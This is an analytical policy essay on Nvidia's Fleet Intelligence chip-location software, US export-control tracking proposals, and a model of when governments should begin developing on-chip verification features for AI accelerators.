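In 2025, Nvidia publicly objected mainly to hardware that someone other than the owner could control. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. He contrasted them with optional software that customers control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company's earlier reply to proposals for tracking devices: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Eastland reports that an industry group that included Nvidia also objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible.

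In December 2025 Nvidia described software that could show customers where their GPUs were. It fitted the company's stated principles, because customers chose whether to install it and could read the source code of the part that ran on their servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, the software only observes, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off smuggled GPUs even if it discovered them in China.

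The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. They must be able to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

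The timing suggests that the software became compulsory when it did for political reasons. Lau and colleagues describe a month in which Nvidia faced allegations that a major customer in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned 11 days later. Nvidia had offered the software for almost a year when it became compulsory, three days before Huang's public hearing in the Senate.

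Nvidia has given few details of how its location verification requirement will work. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that there is no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse. The requirement leaves out foreign customers that are not neoclouds, such as companies running their own data centres.

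Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large number for a new monitoring product but a small share of the total. By the earlier estimate, the first quarter of Vera Rubin shipments alone would have contained about two to three times as many.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures

A small program, called an agent, runs on each server and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. According to Nvidia's technical description, the readings cover power use, temperature, memory bandwidth, hardware errors, the condition of the connections between GPUs, and how busy each GPU is. The agent can't change a server's settings.

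The service can also use attestation to test whether a GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. Nvidia's attestation service compares the GPU's signed measurements with expected values, and the customer sees a pass or a fail. The test runs daily or whenever the customer requests it. It works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper chips such as the H100, even though Hopper GPUs have the keys and can produce attestation reports. Nvidia may therefore have chosen not to support Hopper, and it might be able to add support without new hardware.

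| Information | Where it comes from | Supported chips | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, power use and activity | The agent on the server | Hopper, Blackwell, Vera Rubin | The customer and Nvidia's monitoring service |
| Firmware and configuration | Measurements signed by the GPU | Blackwell, Vera Rubin | Nvidia's attestation service |
| Location | Server readings and communication delays, according to press reports | Not stated | The customer, using Nvidia's tool, for BIS audits |

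The method behind the last row is the least clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server readings and communication delays, but NVIDIA's technical description does not explain how the tool determines location. The method's security depends on which reply is timed. If the GPU itself must sign the reply, the delay limits how far away the GPU can be. If the reply comes from the agent, a smuggler could leave a server in Malaysia to answer promptly and pass the attestation requests on to a GPU in China. The GPU would pass the firmware test, and the location check would still show Malaysia.

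Accuracy is a smaller problem. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The distance formula for these checks implies that placing a chip within 32 km of a landmark server requires a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, so the server would have to be very close. A much coarser result would still distinguish Malaysia from China, but even 32 km is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

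Besides helping to find smuggled chips, the readings could help inspectors compare a developer's declared work with the chip-hours available, because they record how busy each GPU has been. But Nvidia describes signatures only for the GPU's firmware and configuration, so an owner who controls the server might be able to alter the activity readings before they reach Nvidia. High activity also doesn't show whether a GPU was training a model or answering customers' questions.

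Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can see what data it collects. They can't inspect the service that receives the data in the same way, and Nvidia supplies both the keys in the GPUs and the reference values for the firmware test. BIS may be content to rely on an American company that it can fine, but Chinese officials would have no comparable power over Nvidia.

### What the dates show about speed

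Nvidia described its software about seven months after Huizenga introduced the bill, and made it generally available five months later. If Congress had enacted the first version of the bill on the day he introduced it, the 180-day deadline would have fallen on 11 November 2025, about a month before Nvidia described the software. That deadline was ambitious but not absurd for a basic tool on recent chips.

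The record also fits Avellar and Grunewald's estimate that location checks would take about a year to implement, although Nvidia may have started before the bill appeared. The industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible now looks too strong. Its point that tracking was untested is harder to dismiss, because nobody has published a test of Fleet Intelligence against owners trying to cheat, and the software still doesn't cover most of Nvidia's chips about a year after its introduction.

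The bill and the software offer little evidence of how fast a chipmaker could add new circuits. The bill's first deadline does not address the question, and Fleet Intelligence uses keys and attestation functions that Nvidia had already built for other customers.

### Why export tracking is not mutual verification

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches. The absence of that requirement might ease one Chinese concern, but not the wider distrust of American firmware.

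The Act is also deliberately one-sided. Huizenga specifies that it does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about American accelerators, including those in the largest training clusters.

The United States would learn little from the Act about China's own stock of chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling its H200 chips to China, and that another measure in the defence bill would block sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Act would not cover chips designed and made in China. Most of the accelerators it tracked would therefore be in third countries, while an agreement between the United States and China would mainly concern chips in those two countries.

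A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or for what. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing chips, which is why Commerce introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026. A treaty that limited training would need evidence about the computation itself, which neither a location check nor an inventory provides.

The Act would, however, allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman argues that this record-keeping should be compulsory because the records could later help to verify a treaty. They would give inspectors a starting list of chips in third countries, where a state might otherwise rent or hide computing power. For the arrangement to be mutual, the United States and China would each have to open a similar register of its own chips to the other.

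## When starting earlier changes the outcome

New silicon takes years to reach data centres, but an earlier start matters only if it changes whether a feature arrives in time.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a feature takes L years from the start of work, governments will need it N years from now, and work could begin now or after a delay of d years. There are three possible outcomes:

- If N is less than L, the feature is late with either start.
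- If N is at least L but less than L + d, starting now succeeds and waiting fails.
- If N is at least L + d, both starts succeed.

Only the middle case gives a reason to hurry. Its probability depends on when governments will need the feature, which nobody knows. For illustration, we can assume that the need will arise between the start of 2028 and the end of 2037, with every date equally likely.

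If L is four years, work that begins in January 2027 ends in January 2031. Seven of the ten years come after that date, so the chance of being in time is 70 per cent. Starting in January 2028 lowers the chance to 60 per cent. The table also includes the low and high ends of Petrie and Aarne's estimated range for hardware built into the accelerator.

| Lead time | Chance of being in time, starting January 2027 | Starting January 2028 |
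|---|---|---|
| 3.7 years | 73% | 63% |
| 4 years | 70% | 60% |
| 7.9 years | 31% | 21% |

In every row, starting a year later lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, because the need has a 10 per cent chance of arising in each year. On these assumptions, a longer lead time makes success less likely but doesn't make an earlier start any more valuable. If there is only an even chance that governments will need the feature by 2037, starting a year earlier adds only five points.

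A long lead time can weaken the case for starting sooner. Suppose the need for on-chip verification has a 20 per cent chance of arising in each year from 2028, if it has not already arisen. Delaying the start by a year then lowers the chance of having the features in time by about ten percentage points if the lead time is four years, but by only about four points if it is 7.9 years. With the longer lead time, the need will probably arise before the features are ready, even without the delay.

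Political demand can arise faster than chips can be developed. In August 2024, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that two years earlier there had been no apparent need for an international AI safety summit or national AI safety institutes. The report used this to argue for starting early, but it also shows how easily the need could arise before the chips are ready.

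### When a late feature is still useful

The model treats a late feature as worthless, which understates its value. Petrie and colleagues expect verification technology to remain important even if it arrives after extremely powerful AI. An agreement signed in 2029 might last for decades and rely on inspectors until suitable chips were available, in which case a later start would mean relying on inspectors for longer.

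If the need is equally likely to arise at any time over the same ten years, the average wait for a feature that takes four years is about five months when work starts in January 2027 and almost ten months when it starts a year later. These averages count a feature that arrives in time as no wait. For a feature that takes 7.9 years, the average wait rises from 2.4 to 3.1 years. Starting a year later adds about four months to the average wait for the first feature and nine months for the second, so in this case a long lead time strengthens the case for starting now.

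Much therefore depends on whether an agreement could last until the new chips are available. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could probably be verified even very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being checked. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one. They could re-run samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted, but Scher and Thiergart warn that preparing one might take years of collaboration. They list such a data centre among the measures that need early work, along with flexHEGs and tracking existing chips. A government with limited money might do better to start with the substitutes for on-chip features, since an agreement would need those first.

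### The cost of missing one generation

A delay in starting rarely causes an equal delay in sales, because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips each year. A team that starts in January 2027 and needs ten months to design a security block would finish in November 2027. That is in the middle of the period when Nvidia probably freezes the design of its 2029 chips (August 2027 to February 2028, as inferred earlier). If the team started three months later, it would finish in February 2028, at the end of that period.

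Starting three months later moves the block from the 2029 chips to the 2030 chips if Nvidia freezes the design between November and February. If the freeze comes before November, the block goes into the 2030 chips with either start. These two outcomes have equal chances if every date in the period is equally likely. A government could find out whether the delay matters if it could persuade Nvidia to share the real freeze date in confidence.

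Missing the freeze delays a feature by only about a year because the next generation is already in preparation. If the team instead had to wait through another three-year design cycle, the chance of being in time in the four-year example would fall from 70 to 40 per cent. The delay would be longer than a year at companies that release chips less often. OpenAI's Jalapeño and its successor are due about two years apart, so missing a freeze there could mean a delay of about two years.

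Coverage also grows gradually. The table compares first sales in August 2029 and August 2030. It assumes that installed computing power grows 2.5-fold each year and ignores slow early sales and installation.

| Need arises in | Coverage if first sold in 2029 | Coverage if first sold in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2030 | 60% | 0% |
| August 2031 | 84% | 60% |
| August 2032 | 94% | 84% |

Missing a generation therefore matters most if the need comes within about two years of the first sales. Each additional chip with the feature has some value for export tracking, but for a limit on training, having the feature on 84 per cent of chips rather than 60 may matter little if the chips without it are enough for a forbidden run.

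Some uses need very few chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even a small number of prototypes could let governments test AI models in a way that other countries could verify. A feature could be useful for this years before it reached most data centres.

### Installing hardware before agreeing on rules

Specifying features early is difficult because nobody knows what rules the chips will have to check. CNAS replies that a feature can lie dormant until somebody needs it. If most chips already had the feature, a government that decided to use it might need months to switch it on, instead of years to get it built.

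Another reply is to make the rules updateable, as in the flexHEG design. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might require an update every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. Governments could use these updates to impose ever stricter rules, so owners might keep a permanent right to return to a basic set, such as only a limit on the number of chips in a cluster.

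Designers have to decide early what the processor can observe, because updates can change its rules but not the wiring. Ansari notes that most proposed mechanisms focus on training, although developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers questions. Adapting a model after its main training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. A fixed circuit that stopped very large training runs would miss both this adaptation and the extra computation used to answer questions. A processor with access to all the data entering and leaving the chip could receive new code to look for them. This favours specifying broad access to data early and leaving the choice of rule until later.

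Some rules will remain impossible to check on the chip, however flexible the processor is. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Leaving a security feature dormant also has a drawback, because people learn little about a feature nobody uses. Baker and colleagues quote a passage about the iPhone from CNAS's full report. In the early to mid-2010s, owners often got around the phone's secure boot to install unapproved software, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. Apple had years of real attacks to learn from. A verification feature would benefit from similar experience before a treaty depended on it, and could perhaps gain it by first protecting customers' data.

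### Flaws in the first version

The strongest reason to wait is that manufacturers can fix some firmware after sale but usually can't fix circuits. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Mistakes are common throughout chip design. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites industry findings that the share of chips that work first time is at its lowest since 2004, and that testing may take 80 per cent of design effort. Rushing a security feature would put more pressure on that testing.

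NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 to encrypt communications while preserving government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access weakened users' confidence. The comparison is fair for a remote off-switch, but less so for a feature that only signs reports about what a chip has done. Some supporters of tracking also reject off-switches, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* shows.

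The risk of a flaw isn't always a good reason to wait. Suppose Nvidia sells chips with a flawed version of the feature in 2029 and a corrected version in 2030. If it had waited until 2030, the 2029 chips would have lacked the feature. In both cases, inspectors would have to cover the 2029 chips some other way. Chips without the feature might need replacing too, so the cost of replacing flawed chips is not entirely a cost of starting too early.

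This argument fails if the flaw stays secret. A state that discovered the flaw could send false reports that other governments would believe, which would be worse than having no reports. A flawed feature could also expose customers to attack or delay a product launch. Installing an early version in chips is less risky than trusting it, so governments could install it and continue to rely on inspectors until outside experts had tested it thoroughly.

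### Prototypes, specifications and mandates

Starting now could mean paying for prototypes, publishing a specification or requiring chipmakers to include a feature. These commitments differ greatly in cost and in how easily a government could reverse them.

| Commitment | Main cost | If it proves mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Fund prototypes | Grants, from a few million dollars to perhaps $100 million | The funder stops paying |
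| Publish a specification | Time from engineers and security experts | The authors revise it, but chips past their freeze keep the old version |
| Mandate a feature | Design, testing and possible launch delays at every chipmaker | Later chips can drop it, but chips already sold keep the circuits |

Prototypes can be cheap. The interim report describes a project to build a flexHEG demonstration from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, though the demonstration was not meant to be fully secure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests a more expensive option, a defence contract with Nvidia that the US government could make the company prioritise under the Defense Production Act. That would have some of the best chip designers working on the problem without yet requiring the features in commercial chips.

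Suppose that starting a $100 million programme a year early raises the chance of having the feature in time by five percentage points. By the model's rough estimate, the early start is worthwhile if having the feature in time is worth more than $2 billion. Assuming that a year's delay would save the whole $100 million raises this threshold, while leaving out chipmakers' costs and assuming that they adopt the result lowers it.

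Baker and colleagues suggest starting with development and pilot programmes, then having world-class security teams attack the designs, and only then manufacturing them. This would reserve the best attackers' scarce time for designs that had already passed simpler tests. Some testing could begin immediately on existing AI chips, and CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws in their security features.

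A specification is more useful to chipmakers than a prototype alone, because it tells them what to build. CNAS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and example designs. Suppose governments won't order a feature until two years before they need it, and the feature then takes four years to deliver. It would arrive two years late. If writing and testing a specification took 16 months of those four years, as it did for the first version of Caliptra, doing that work beforehand would cut the delay to eight months.

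The literature supports mandates less strongly than its urgent language might suggest. Ansari sees almost no room for delay but opposes enacting rules that depend on undeveloped mechanisms, because unenforceable laws would damage regulators' credibility. Ansari would fund the research instead. Petrie and colleagues also want research to begin as soon as possible, and suggest that governments create demand by requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips they buy for high-security work. CNAS goes further, proposing a government working group to introduce on-chip mechanisms in stages, with the aim of covering all export-controlled data-centre chips.

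The main lead time starts only when the accelerator's manufacturer begins active work, so a cheaper commitment, such as a grant to outside researchers in January 2027, would not by itself produce the ten-point gain in the example. The grant would shorten the work that remained once a chipmaker joined. The chipmaker could also reserve space and connections for a security block while others were still testing it. A government could then wait until shortly before the design freeze to decide whether to require the block, without delaying it by a chip generation.
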